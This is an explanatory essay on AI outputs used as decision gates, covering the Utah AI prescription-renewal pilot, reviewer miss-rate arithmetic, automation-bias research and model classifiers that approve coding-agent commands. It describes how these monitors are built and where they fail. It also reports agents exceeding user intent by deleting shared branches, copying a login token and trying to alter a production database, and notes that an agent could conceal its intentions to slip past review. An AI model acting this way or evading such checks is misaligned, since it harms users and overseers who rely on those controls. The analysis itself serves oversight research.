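# AI judgments as irreversible gates in workflows

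## What changes when a model's advice becomes the decision

Organisations use AI models to judge individual cases, such as whether a payment is fraudulent, a command is safe to run, or an applicant qualifies for a benefit. The judgment can be an *advisory output*, which a person must consider before anything happens, or a *gate*, which alone determines whether something proceeds. An organisation can turn advice into a gate without changing the model, by removing the person's review. The model then makes the same mistakes as before, but more of them take effect, and some cannot be reversed.

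### One prescription, two workflows

In Utah, an AI system built by the company Doctronic is due to move from advising on prescription renewals to deciding them. The Utah Department of Commerce's January 2026 announcement, *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, describes the first state-approved programme in the United States to let an AI system legally take part in decisions on renewing prescriptions. According to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, the programme covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as hypertension, diabetes and depression, and the state hopes to help patients who struggle to get renewals because of cost or a shortage of clinicians.

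Suppose a patient's blood-pressure tablets are running out, and a newly diagnosed condition has made the drug unsafe for her. The system misses this and recommends renewal. In phase one, which covers the first 250 patients according to Healthesystems, a physician reviews the renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. If the physician spots the problem, the patient never gets the tablets. In phase two, which covers the next 1,000 patients, a physician reviews the prescription only after it goes out, so the patient may have been taking the drug for days by the time the physician spots the problem. A pharmacist can still refer any renewal to a Doctronic physician, which keeps a human check in place, though a much looser one. IT Brief UK reports that the 250 are counted separately for each class of medication, and that later renewals in a class proceed autonomously.

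In the pilot's first five months, all within phase one, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The sample was small and the company's own physicians did the reporting. Still, at those rates, physicians would disagree with about 65 of the 720 renewals recommended for every 1,000 requests. Some of those disagreements may be trivial, and in some the physician may be wrong. The physician can hold back all 65 in phase one, but in phase two they all go to the pharmacy. By July 2026 the state's medical board wanted the pilot halted, according to *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026).

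A *false allow* is a harmful or ineligible case that the gate lets pass, such as an unsafe prescription renewal. A *false block* is a harmless or eligible case that the gate stops, such as a renewal refused to a patient who should have had her tablets. The expected number of each depends partly on the *base rate*, the share of all incoming cases that are harmful or ineligible.

### Where advice ends

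Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978) set out ten levels of automation to describe how people and computers divide the work of controlling remotely operated underwater vehicles. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens restated the levels in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), roughly as follows. The right-hand column shows what happens if the person does nothing.

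| Level | What the computer does | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | Nothing happens |
| 2–4 | Lists the options, narrows them to a few, or suggests one | Nothing happens |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Nothing happens |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The action runs |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The action has already run |
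| 8–9 | Acts, and informs the person only on request or at its own discretion | The action has already run |
| 10 | Acts on its own and ignores the person | The action has already run |

A model's advice becomes the decision between level 5, where a distracted reviewer delays the action, and level 6, where the same distraction lets it go ahead. Utah's phase one is at level 5 and phase two at about level 7. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out a more recent vocabulary. It distinguishes a person *in the loop*, who must approve each decision before it takes effect, from one *on the loop*, who monitors and steps in on exceptions, and one *over the loop*, who sets objectives and reviews overall performance.

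Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens also split automation into four functions, each of which can be automated to a different level. These are gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. This distinction matters in Utah because even in phase one the software gathers and analyses the facts, and the physician comes in at the end. "The AI is still doing all the work," Matt Pavelle, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare.

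Neither vocabulary covers how carefully the person checks the output. If a reviewer approves everything, a level 5 system has the same effect as a level 7 one. The output is then a *de facto gate*, meaning that it is formally advisory but almost always followed. Courts have also begun to look beyond an output's formal status, as the EU's Court of Justice did with credit scores in its 2023 SCHUFA ruling.

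### How much harm a reviewer removes

Three quantities are enough for a first estimate. Let b be the base rate. Let f be the share of harmful cases that the model misses, and h the share of those missed cases that the reviewer misses as well. Harm then gets through at these rates:

with the reviewer: b × f × h

without the reviewer: b × f

If a reviewer misses a fraction h of the harmful cases that the model misses, removing the reviewer multiplies the number of harmful cases that get through by 1/h. Suppose a model screens 100,000 cases, of which 2% are harmful, and misses 10% of the harmful ones, or 200 cases. A reviewer with h = 0.2 catches 160 of these, so removing that reviewer raises the number that get through from 40 to 200, a fivefold increase. A reviewer with h = 0.95 catches only 10, so removing that reviewer raises the number from 190 to 200, or about 5%.

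The base rate and the model's miss rate both cancel out of the multiplier. A better model leaves fewer errors to multiply, but the factor stays at 1/h as long as the reviewer's habits stay the same. A reassuring trial can also mislead. If a company drops human review and sees no rise in harm, its model may be excellent, or its reviewers may have contributed almost nothing, as when h = 0.95, so that the model was already acting as a gate in practice.

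False blocks follow the same arithmetic. Let k be the share of harmless cases that the model wrongly stops, and m the share of those wrong stops that the reviewer leaves in place. Harmless cases stay blocked at a rate of (1 − b) × k × m with the reviewer and (1 − b) × k without, so removal multiplies false blocks by 1/m. Suppose the model wrongly stops 3% of harmless cases, and suppose for simplicity that the reviewer is equally careful in both directions:

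| Per 100,000 cases | Reviewer misses 20% of the model's errors | Reviewer misses 95% | No reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful cases let through | 40 | 190 | 200 |
| Harmless cases stopped | 588 | 2,793 | 2,940 |

The bottom row is much larger because harmless cases are much more common. This model correctly stops 1,800 harmful cases and wrongly stops 2,940 harmless ones, so without a reviewer, 62% of the cases it blocks should have gone through. The values of h and m can differ widely for the same person, since a reviewer who fears blame for a disaster may check approvals closely but accept refusals with little scrutiny.

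The 1/h rule carries an assumption that favours the reviewer: that harmful cases the model correctly flags stay stopped. Real reviewers sometimes overrule a correct alarm. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, gave the fuller equation in a study of radiologists who read breast X-rays with the help of software that marks suspicious areas. They added the reader's failures on cases where the machine succeeds to the failures on cases where it fails. If g is the share of correctly flagged harmful cases that the reviewer lets through anyway, harm with the reviewer becomes

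b × [f × h + (1 − f) × g].

If a model misses 10% of harmful cases (f = 0.1) and a reviewer misses 20% of those (h = 0.2), a reviewer who overrules more than about 9% of the model's correct alarms lets more harm through than the model would alone. This is a real argument for automation wherever people override a sound model on a hunch. Strigini and colleagues showed that improving the model cannot bring the combined failure rate below g, the rate at which the reviewer overrules correct alarms, unless the reviewer changes too. An organisation can avoid the problem by letting reviewers stop cases but never release them, but then every false block goes uncorrected.

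### Why h needs its own measurement

Testing reviewers on a random batch of harmful cases will usually give too low a value for h, because the cases the model gets wrong tend to be hard for people as well.

Strigini and colleagues give an example with invented but realistic values. Nine cancers in ten are "easy". The machine misses 7% of these, and the reader misses 18% of the easy cancers the machine missed and 14% of the rest. The other one in ten is "difficult". The machine misses 41% of these, and the reader misses 90% of the difficult cancers the machine missed and 40% of the rest. Overall, the reader misses 19% of all cancers but 46% of those the machine missed, because difficult cases make up about 39% of the machine's misses. Anyone who took h to be 0.19 would expect human review to cut the machine's misses by a factor of five, when the true factor is a little over two.

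The two kinds of error coincide both because some cases are difficult and because the reviewer has seen the model's answer. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, found that readers using CAD software recognised 21% of the cancers it had left unmarked, while a separate group without it recognised 46% of the same cancers. For those cases, h was 0.79 with the software, compared with a miss rate of 0.54 without it. Formal models of human–AI teams often leave out this influence. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) states the usual assumption, that neither side has access to the other's output, and acknowledges that it may not hold in many real deployments. It does not hold in a review workflow, because the reviewer's job is to read the model's output.

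In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) defines a ratio that organisations can use to measure this problem in software, where one AI model writes code and another checks it. The ratio is the checker's miss rate on the writer's own flaws divided by its miss rate on flaws that testers planted independently. A ratio of 1 means that the two models fail independently, and a ratio above 1 means that they tend to fail together. In the mammography example, the equivalent ratio is about 2.5. The ratio matters more when a second model replaces the human reviewer, because models with overlapping training data may share blind spots even if different companies sell them. Ghanem reports that researchers have measured such shared errors between pairs of models, but he only hypothesises that these errors extend across building, defending and testing.

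Agreement rates, the figure organisations most often have to hand, do not reveal h either. The Utah physicians rejected 9% of the recommended renewals, or about 6.5% of all requests. If every rejection was right, that 6.5% equals b × f × (1 − h), the errors the reviewers caught. The unsafe renewals they missed would then be another 1.6% of all requests if they caught 80% of bad renewals, or another 6.5% if they caught only half. The published 91% agreement rate is consistent with both. To distinguish between them, someone has to give the reviewers cases that the model approved and that are known to be bad, in the ordinary queue and with the model's approval attached.

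The share of a model's errors that reviewers miss can also change. Strigini and colleagues warned that readers might grow less attentive as they came to see the machine as more dependable. If a new version of a model makes half as many errors but its reviewers, trusting it more, miss twice the share of them, the same amount of harm gets through as before. The reviewers now look half as useful, and the case for removing them looks stronger.

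### What else changes with the reviewer gone

The formula gives a rate per case, but removing the reviewer usually changes the number of cases too. Software isn't limited to the number of files a physician can read in a day, and removing that limit is often the reason for automating. If the workflow in the example loses its careful reviewer and takes on ten times as many cases, false allows rise from 40 to 2,000. Losing the reviewer accounts for a factor of five in that fiftyfold increase, and the added cases account for a factor of ten.

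A model can also repeat the same error across many cases. If it mishandles one drug interaction, it can do so for every patient who takes that pair of drugs, whereas a hundred tired physicians make their mistakes on different patients. The error rate may rise further once people who would gain from a wrong approval learn that no one checks the model's decisions, since they can keep submitting variations until one passes. Exposure to such adversaries is one of Ghanem's five criteria for how much autonomy to grant, along with consequence, reversibility, urgency and how easily someone can verify the result.

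Any fair comparison has to include the value of speed. With a base rate of 2%, review delays 98 harmless cases for every 2 harmful ones. In medicine, delay can itself do harm, since a patient who waits two weeks for a signature may go two weeks without treatment. A reviewer with h = 0.95 causes almost the full delay but gives very little protection. Such a role needs to be redesigned or abolished.

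Responsibility becomes harder to assign. In the Utah pilot, a Doctronic physician's name goes on the new prescription, Drug Topics (2026) reports. The company has taken out malpractice insurance that explicitly covers the AI system, and its co-founder Adam Oskowitz told IT Brief UK, "We will take the risk." Insurance settles who pays an injured patient, but a named physician who never saw the file could not have prevented the error. Ghanem argues that current governance rules do not allow organisations to delegate accountability to a machine. If so, when a model becomes a de facto gate, a person is still answerable for its decisions.

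The least visible loss is information about the model's errors. During phase one, Doctronic must send the state a monthly report listing the requests, the system's approvals and denials, and the physician's decision on each. Every disagreement between the system and the physician is a possible model error. When review stops, the organisation no longer gets this information and has to rely on complaints from the people affected. A patient whose renewal is refused knows at once and has good reason to object, but a patient who receives an unsafe renewal may fall ill months later without connecting the illness to the prescription. A fraudster whose claim is approved won't report it either. An organisation that adjusts its gate in response to complaints will therefore tend to loosen it, reducing false blocks but increasing the false allows that go unreported.

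### Decisions that come undone too late

"Irreversible" covers two situations that organisations often confuse. Some acts are permanent: a patient cannot un-take a tablet, and a company cannot recall a customer list once strangers have copied it. In other cases, an organisation can easily reverse the decision but not the damage. A clinic can grant a wrongly refused prescription renewal a week later, but the patient has still missed a week of doses. A marketplace can reopen a seller's account in January, but the seller has already lost the Christmas trade. The records will show that the error was corrected, so an organisation that counts only uncorrected errors will miss the harm.

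The distinction matters for any review that comes after the act, as in Utah's phase two. Let u be the share of errors caught in later review that someone puts right before they do damage. Harm then occurs at a rate of

b × f × [1 − (1 − h) × u].

If every correction comes in time, u is 1 and the result is b × f × h, the same as for review beforehand. If none does, u is 0 and the result is b × f, the same as with no review. The careful reviewer in the example catches 80% of the model's misses, so 40 cases cause harm when every correction is timely, 120 when half are, and 200 when none is. In phase two of the Utah pilot, u depends on whether the physician opens the file before the patient takes the medication.

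## How well people check automated recommendations

The value of a human reviewer depends mainly on h, the share of a model's missed harmful cases that the reviewer also misses. Since 2025, several research groups have come close to measuring h by giving doctors, teachers and paid online workers advice they knew was wrong. In the largest of these experiments, h was about 0.2 for simple mistakes and about 0.7 for errors that took some understanding to notice. Some of the remedies researchers have tried help a little, and others may do harm.

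### Why people stop checking

*Automation complacency* is reduced checking of a system because it usually works. *Automation bias* is following a system's output against available evidence (an error of commission) or missing a problem because the system raised no alarm (an error of omission). A physician makes the first error by signing a renewal that the patient's chart plainly rules out, and the second by overlooking a dangerous drug combination because the software flagged nothing. The readers in Alberdi and colleagues' mammography study who overlooked unmarked cancers also made errors of omission.

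Researchers used to study automation complacency and automation bias separately. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments on both and explained them together by how people divide their attention. Complacency appears when people have several things to do at once and their manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. Someone with a full inbox has to neglect something, and a system that rarely fails looks like the safest choice. If that person never checks the underlying facts, they will miss problems the system doesn't flag (errors of omission) and follow its wrong recommendations (errors of commission). Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that experts are as prone to this as novices, and that simple practice or training does not get rid of it.

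Reviewers neglect checks more as they gain experience with a good system, because each approval that turns out fine leads them to expect that the next check will be wasted too, as it often is. The model in the earlier example approves 95,260 of its 100,000 cases, and about 1 in 476 of those approvals is harmful. A reviewer who spends five minutes on each approval will work about 40 hours for every harmful case. If the model's miss rate falls from 10% to 1%, that becomes nearly 400 hours. The reviewer does all this checking, but the benefit goes to a patient or customer the reviewer will never meet. An employer who also counts files closed per day gives reviewers another reason to stop checking.

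### Rare errors are easier to miss

Boredom and workload aside, people are worse at finding things that rarely appear. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images resembling X-rayed luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. This *low-prevalence effect* occurs partly because people who keep finding nothing give up sooner on each image.

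A good model creates these conditions because it removes most of the harmful cases before the reviewer sees any. In the example above, harmful cases make up 0.2% of the approvals, a fifth of the lowest rate that Wolfe and colleagues tested. Their percentages do not carry over directly, because reading a prescription file differs from scanning a suitcase. But the effect undermines the assumption that h stays constant as the model improves.

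The total harm still falls. In 1,000 of the luggage images, volunteers would miss 35 of 500 tools at the high rate and 3 of 10 at the low one, so the number of tools drops fiftyfold but the number missed drops only about twelvefold. A better model is therefore worth having, but an organisation that multiplies its new miss rate by its reviewers' old h will underestimate how many errors get through.

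Rarity also affects approvals and refusals differently. In the same example, 62% of the cases the model stops are harmless, so a reviewer checking refusals often finds mistakes, while one checking approvals almost never does. This alone should make reviewers better at rescuing wrongly stopped cases than at catching wrongly approved ones, though fear of blame may have the opposite effect.

Few experiments on AI advice make bad recommendations as rare as they are in a real queue, because it is impractical to show people hundreds of good recommendations for each bad one. In the experiments below, participants who received bad advice usually received it in around half their cases. Reviewers in a real queue may well do worse than these participants.

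### What reviewers miss

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial run in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 participating physicians had completed a 20-hour course on language models, which included how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians had access to the unaltered recommendations, and the other half had access to a set in which the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six. Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group they came from. The group with unaltered recommendations averaged 84.9% and the group with flawed ones averaged 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

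Those averages cover all six cases. If the whole loss fell on the three cases with errors, scores there dropped by about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so not everyone read the bad advice.

However, the trial had no group working without AI, so some of the gap may come from the second group missing good advice rather than harm from the bad advice. These two explanations have different implications for a gate. Every participant had also taken the course, so the trial could not measure how much the course helped.

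A much larger experiment, *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), shows which errors get past people. The researchers asked 2,784 online workers to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' greenhouse gas reports. Each screen showed a table from a report and a value "according to the AI", which the worker accepted or marked wrong. The researchers had written the values themselves, basing the wrong ones on the kinds of mistake that language models had made on the same task. They scored the last seven of ten tables, four of which came with a wrong value.

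| What was wrong with the AI's figure | Workers who caught it | h |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong digits | 82% | 0.18 |
| A real figure from the table, but for another year or category of emissions | about 77% | 0.23 |
| A figure that broke the task's rules on what counts | 31% | 0.69 |

The bottom row matters most for gates. Ordinary software can catch many wrong digits by comparing the value with the table. Organisations usually keep a person in the workflow to catch errors of the third kind, where someone has to understand the rule and see that the case falls outside it. The crowdworkers missed more than two thirds of these errors. They had only a short tutorial, and trained accountants would presumably do better, but a single h averaged over all three rows would still hide this weakness.

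The direction of an error can also matter. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 teachers in Greece a piece of student work marked 5 out of 10. They told some teachers that a colleague had marked it and others that an AI system had. A checklist showed which of the five answers were correct, so any teacher could work out the fair mark. The fair mark was 8 in one version, so the 5 was too harsh, and 2 in the other, so it was too lenient.

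When the mark was too harsh and came from a colleague, teachers' own marks ended up 1.4 points from the fair one on average. The AI label added another 0.3 points, or 22%, after adjustment for the teachers' backgrounds, though the unadjusted averages differ by only 0.2. When the mark was too lenient, the label made no detectable difference. Most of the remaining error was unrelated to AI, since teachers also stuck too close to a colleague's wrong mark. But teachers corrected wrongly harsh marks less when they thought a machine had given them, and a wrongly harsh mark resembles a wrongly refused claim. If the pattern holds outside schools, reviewers would leave more false blocks in place.

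The reason for this is less clear. "When it's being strict, people read that as competence," Megalokonomou said in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* (2026). Yet the teachers rated the AI grader as less able than the human one in both versions. Goulas and colleagues also found that younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those confident with technology deferred most, though the differences between these groups are uncertain. The remaining errors are more worrying because the task was easier than real marking, with a checklist that almost gave teachers the answer, although no student's future depended on them.

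People who check one case at a time can't see some errors, such as a consistent racial bias. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) gave 528 people four minutes to pick three of five job candidates for interview. Four candidates were equally qualified, two of them white and two either Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth was plainly unsuitable. Without AI advice, participants favoured white and non-white candidates at similar rates. The researchers then added recommendations from a simulated AI whose bias was based on measurements of real models. When it favoured white candidates for high-status jobs 74% of the time, participants favoured them 75% of the time. When it recommended only white candidates for those jobs, participants favoured white candidates about 90% of the time. They followed a bias towards non-white candidates just as closely.

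The candidates in this experiment were equally good, so each shortlist was defensible, and the discrimination existed only in the pattern across many of them. Participants could also follow the AI to break a tie without choosing a weaker candidate, so the effect may shrink where one applicant is clearly better. Distrusting the AI offered limited protection, since participants who called its recommendations poor were still 44.6% less likely to favour white candidates for high-status jobs when it recommended only non-white ones.

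### Remedies aimed at the reviewer

The evidence that training helps is thin. Flawed advice still hurt the performance of the physicians in Pakistan after twenty hours of training, though untrained physicians might have done worse. There is some evidence for warnings. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute ran three experiments in a medical setting and found that warnings reduced how far people took on an AI's bias. In one experiment, 93% of the people who had been warned said afterwards that they had noticed errors, against 81.6% of the others. But people can notice that a system makes errors and still fail to catch a particular one. Megalokonomou makes a similar point about teachers, and her team is developing training that shows people when their own judgement is likely to slip.

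Participants who took a test of unconscious racial associations before screening job candidates were up to 13% more likely to pick people who did not fit the stereotype for the job. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) presents the test as a possible way to reduce bias. The support is weak because, although Wilson and colleagues found a significant overall interaction between task order and job status, none of the individual comparisons reached significance.

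Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) report the most encouraging result for doctors in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They tested nudges, which are changes in presentation that steer people without restricting their choices. Seventy-two physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice for three of the cases contained serious planted errors. One group saw only the advice, while the other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic-light colour. Qazi and colleagues report that the second group scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a confidence interval of 1.4 to 13.9, so the benefit could be substantial or barely noticeable.

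It is also debatable whether this was a nudge, because the traffic light averaged the ratings of three other language models from different families and so gave the physicians a second machine opinion. That opinion was probably good here, since the researchers had planted the errors in ChatGPT's advice and the other models were unlikely to share them. When ChatGPT makes its own errors, models with similar training data may make the same ones, and the light could turn green on a wrong diagnosis. Ghanem's ratio of shared to independent misses would be worth measuring for the traffic light before a hospital relied on it. The second group got both cues together, so nobody can yet tell which one helped.

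Explanations, which are meant to help reviewers spot bad reasons behind a model's recommendations, have a more mixed record. Vanderbilt University's *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence assisted decision making in medicine* (2026) summarises a scoping review of 45 medical studies, which found that explanations can raise clinicians' trust in wrong recommendations as well as right ones.

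Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, studied how this happens. They had 200 people judge whether used cars were worth more or less than $15,000, with help from an AI set to be right half the time. About half the participants also saw which features of each car had pushed the AI's estimate up or down. People who found the AI more transparent were less likely to switch from a right answer to a wrong one, other things being equal. But they also trusted its competence more and held it more responsible for the outcome, and both attitudes were associated with more switches from right to wrong. In the statistical model, the second effect outweighed the first.

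Explanations could plausibly backfire in this way, but the researchers randomised only the explanations, not the trust or the sense of responsibility. The simple correlation between seeing explanations and making wrong switches was 0.105, too small to distinguish from zero with 200 people. It is fair to conclude that explanations are an unreliable safeguard, but too early to say that they are harmful.

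In the greenhouse gas experiment, Beck and colleagues offered half the workers a £0.75 bonus for finishing in the most accurate tenth, but it made no meaningful difference. Perhaps the sum was too small, or the workers were already trying and could not catch the hard errors.

The design of the form had a clearer effect. Workers who had to type in the correct value whenever they flagged an error flagged fewer values, so they accepted more wrong figures and rejected fewer right ones. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%. This is still a bad trade for a gate that guards against something irreversible, because a wrong approval may do far more harm than a wrong refusal. The same thing will happen wherever approving takes one click and rejecting takes a written justification. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group find the errors and another correct them, though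 they did not test this.

Organisations can also ask reviewers for their own opinion before showing them the model's, which Matschak and colleagues recommend and which should reduce the influence of the model's answer. Their own experiment suggests that this is not enough. Participants committed to an answer before seeing the AI's, yet over twelve tasks they switched from a right answer to a wrong one 0.995 times on average, compared with 0.6 switches from wrong to right. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders with 70 clinicians. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, those who gave their own first scored 82%, and clinicians with conventional resources scored 75%. The difference between the two orders was not significant. The AI in that trial gave mostly good advice, so the result is weak evidence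 about how well either order helps clinicians catch bad advice. Recording first opinions also lets the organisation count how often reviewers change their minds after seeing the model's answer, and how often they were right to.

### Good advice that people reject

Reviewers can also rely too little on automated recommendations. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave diagnostic cases to 50 physicians, half of whom had access to a language model. Access did not significantly improve their reasoning. The model working alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it, so those who had it missed most of the possible gain. The experiment used an early model and prompts written by researchers, but its results are hard to reconcile with the idea that people simply follow automated recommendations.

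In the greenhouse gas experiment, one of the AI's figures was correct but looked wrong to anyone who did not know two methods of counting emissions from purchased electricity. Only 21% of workers handled it correctly. Beck and colleagues cite earlier research in which people turned against an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when it outperformed humans overall. In their own experiment, however, whether the AI's first three figures were all right or all wrong had no meaningful effect on how workers treated the next seven. Workers' prior attitudes did predict their performance. Those who were sceptical of AI caught more of its errors and were more accurate overall, but they also rejected more of its correct figures.

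Telling reviewers to be more suspicious of a model can let more harmful cases through. Suppose a model misses 200 of 2,000 harmful cases and stops the other 1,800. If its reviewers miss half of the 200 and wrongly release 2% of the 1,800, 136 harmful cases get through. Suppose a campaign to make reviewers think for themselves then lowers the share they miss to 30% but raises the share they wrongly release to 5%. The reviewers now catch more of the model's mistakes, but 150 harmful cases get through.

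### What to measure before relying on a reviewer

The central measurement is still h, taken with planted test cases. These should be errors the model actually makes, and they should be rare enough that reviewers do not start expecting them. If one file in ten is a test, the test removes the low-prevalence effect, and the measured h will be too low. The workload must also be realistic, because complacency appears when other tasks compete for attention. Reviewers tested in a quiet training room will do better than they would at work.

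The results then need to be split by type of error and by reviewer. A reviewer who catches four in five typing errors may still pass most of the cases that break a rule. If those cases cause the irreversible harm, the miss rate for those cases is the one to use. An average h of 0.4 can describe a team in which everyone misses 40% of errors, or one in which half the reviewers miss 10% and the other half miss 70%. In the second team, the chance of stopping a dangerous case depends on which reviewer gets it.

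Some reviewers should judge the same cases without seeing the model's output. If they catch many more of the errors, as the unaided mammogram readers did, the output is misleading reviewers, and the organisation should try hiding it until they have recorded their own view. If they miss just as many, the cases are too hard for them or the file lacks the facts they need, and changing the screen layout will not help.

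An organisation also has to count the correct alarms that reviewers override and the wrong refusals they let stand, because a fix that improves one figure can worsen another. For decisions about people, it needs to compare outcomes between groups across many cases, since no individual reviewer can see a pattern like the one in the hiring experiment.

Time spent per file is a poor substitute for these measurements. The workers checking emissions figures spent an average of 54 seconds when the AI was wrong and 55 when it was right. They would have looked diligent in a log of those times, but nobody could have used it to tell which errors they were missing. All these figures also go out of date when the model changes, because a new version makes different and less frequent mistakes. Until an organisation has measured its reviewers on the version it is running, the prudent value for h in its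 risk estimate is 1, the same as for a workflow with no reviewer.

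## Models that approve the actions of coding agents

A coding agent is an AI model that works on a software project by reading files, changing them and running commands. Some commands can do lasting damage, such as wiping a database or publishing a password, so agents have usually asked the user before running them. During 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies had a second model decide whether to approve commands instead of the user. Anthropic also measured how well people review commands by planting dangerous ones among ordinary ones, which is close to the test that reviewers in any workflow need.

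### Why users stop reading the prompts

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes incidents from the company's internal log in which the agent was trying to help but went further than the user intended. The agent deleted shared branches (parallel versions of a project) after misreading an instruction, copied an engineer's login token to a computing cluster, and tried to alter a production database.

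Users accepted 93% of the prompts according to that article, and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published five months later. *Approval fatigue* is the habit of approving requests after seeing many of them. A high approval rate does not prove approval fatigue, since most commands are harmless. Users' settings are better evidence. By June 2026, 5% of active command-line users had told Claude Code to run any command without asking, and another 43% had exempted every command that starts an interpreter such as Python. This exemption is almost as broad, because a Python script can also delete files. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off.

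OpenAI saw the same behaviour among people using its own agent, Codex. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that a sizeable minority of internal users let through every command beginning with "python". In a survey of 203 users of coding agents, described in CodeReport Global's *AI Coding Agent Permissions* (2026), 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code still often approved some kind of action without a close look. For many users, then, the second model replaces approvals they gave without much thought or a prompt they had already switched off.

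### How auto mode decides

Claude Code's version of the second model is called auto mode. A proposed action goes through these steps:

1. Claude Code immediately allows actions that cannot change anything, such as reading or searching files, and commands that the user has specifically exempted. It suspends very broad exemptions, such as the one for Python, while auto mode is on.
2. It also allows edits to files inside the project folder, on the grounds that users can inspect and reverse them with version control, software that keeps earlier versions of each file.
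3. Everything else goes to a separate model, the classifier. It first gives a bare yes or no on whether to block, under an instruction to err towards blocking. If the answer is no, the action runs.
4. If the answer is yes, the classifier considers the same material again, this time reasoning before it decides. If it changes its answer, the action runs.
5. If it still blocks the action, the agent receives the denial and the reason, with an instruction to find a safer route and not to work around the block.
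6. After three denials in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. In an unattended run with no user to ask, it stops.

The classifier applies more than twenty rules against actions such as irreversible deletion, sending data outside the company and switching off security logs. It also has to judge whether the user has consented to an action. A request to "clean up old branches" leaves unclear whether the agent may delete the copies that colleagues share, so the classifier should block that deletion.

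Anthropic gives the classifier only the user's messages and the agent's commands. It leaves out the agent's explanations so that they cannot lead the classifier to approve a bad action. It also leaves out the output of earlier commands, because an attacker might have hidden instructions there. As a result, when the agent issues a command to cancel job abc123, the classifier may have no information about whose job that is.

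In this design the classifier both allows and blocks actions on its own, and a person normally gets involved only after repeated blocks. When it wrongly blocks an action, the only consequence is usually one retry as the agent looks for another way, but an action it wrongly allows runs immediately and no one is notified. In GitHub's Copilot tools (2026), a model instead lets clearly safe requests proceed and sends all others to the user. This gives users more say over blocked actions, but a dangerous command that looks clearly safe to the model still runs without review.

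### How Auto-review decides

OpenAI released Auto-review for Codex in April 2026. Codex normally works in a *sandbox*, a restricted environment that limits which files it can change and whether it can reach the internet. Actions within those limits run without review. When an action would exceed them, Auto-review has a second Codex agent decide whether to allow it.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied 7. After four of the denials Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. Auto-review therefore interrupted the user three times, whereas manual approval would have done so 720 times.

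| | Auto mode in Claude Code | Auto-review in Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Runs without review | Reading, specifically exempted commands, edits in the project folder | Anything the sandbox permits |
| What the reviewing model sees | The user's messages and the agent's commands | Those, plus the agent's visible updates and the output of its commands |
| Limit on denials | 3 in a row or 20 in a session | 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews in one turn |

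The limits in the right-hand column come from OpenAI's product documentation, *Auto-review*, which also describes an override. A user can approve a single retry of one denied action, but the reviewer checks the action again and can still deny it.

Unlike a classifier, a sandbox enforces its limits whatever a model concludes. But it cannot prevent harm within those limits. If Codex overwrites an afternoon's unsaved work in a folder it is allowed to change, the reviewer never sees the command. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that a model hiding its intentions could act within the sandbox or write a request that looks harmless.

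The seven denials, like the Utah physicians' rejections, do not show how many errors got through. Even if all seven were correct, the reviewer missed about one other dangerous action if it catches 90% of them, or 93 others if it catches 7%. Both rates appear in the tests below.

Codex uses Auto-review only when a user or administrator selects it. Internally, OpenAI (2026) combines it with a list of permitted internet addresses, rules for particular commands, and logs that its security team can search. OpenAI's later guidance on agents that run continuously still includes Auto-review among the controls.

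### The first error rates

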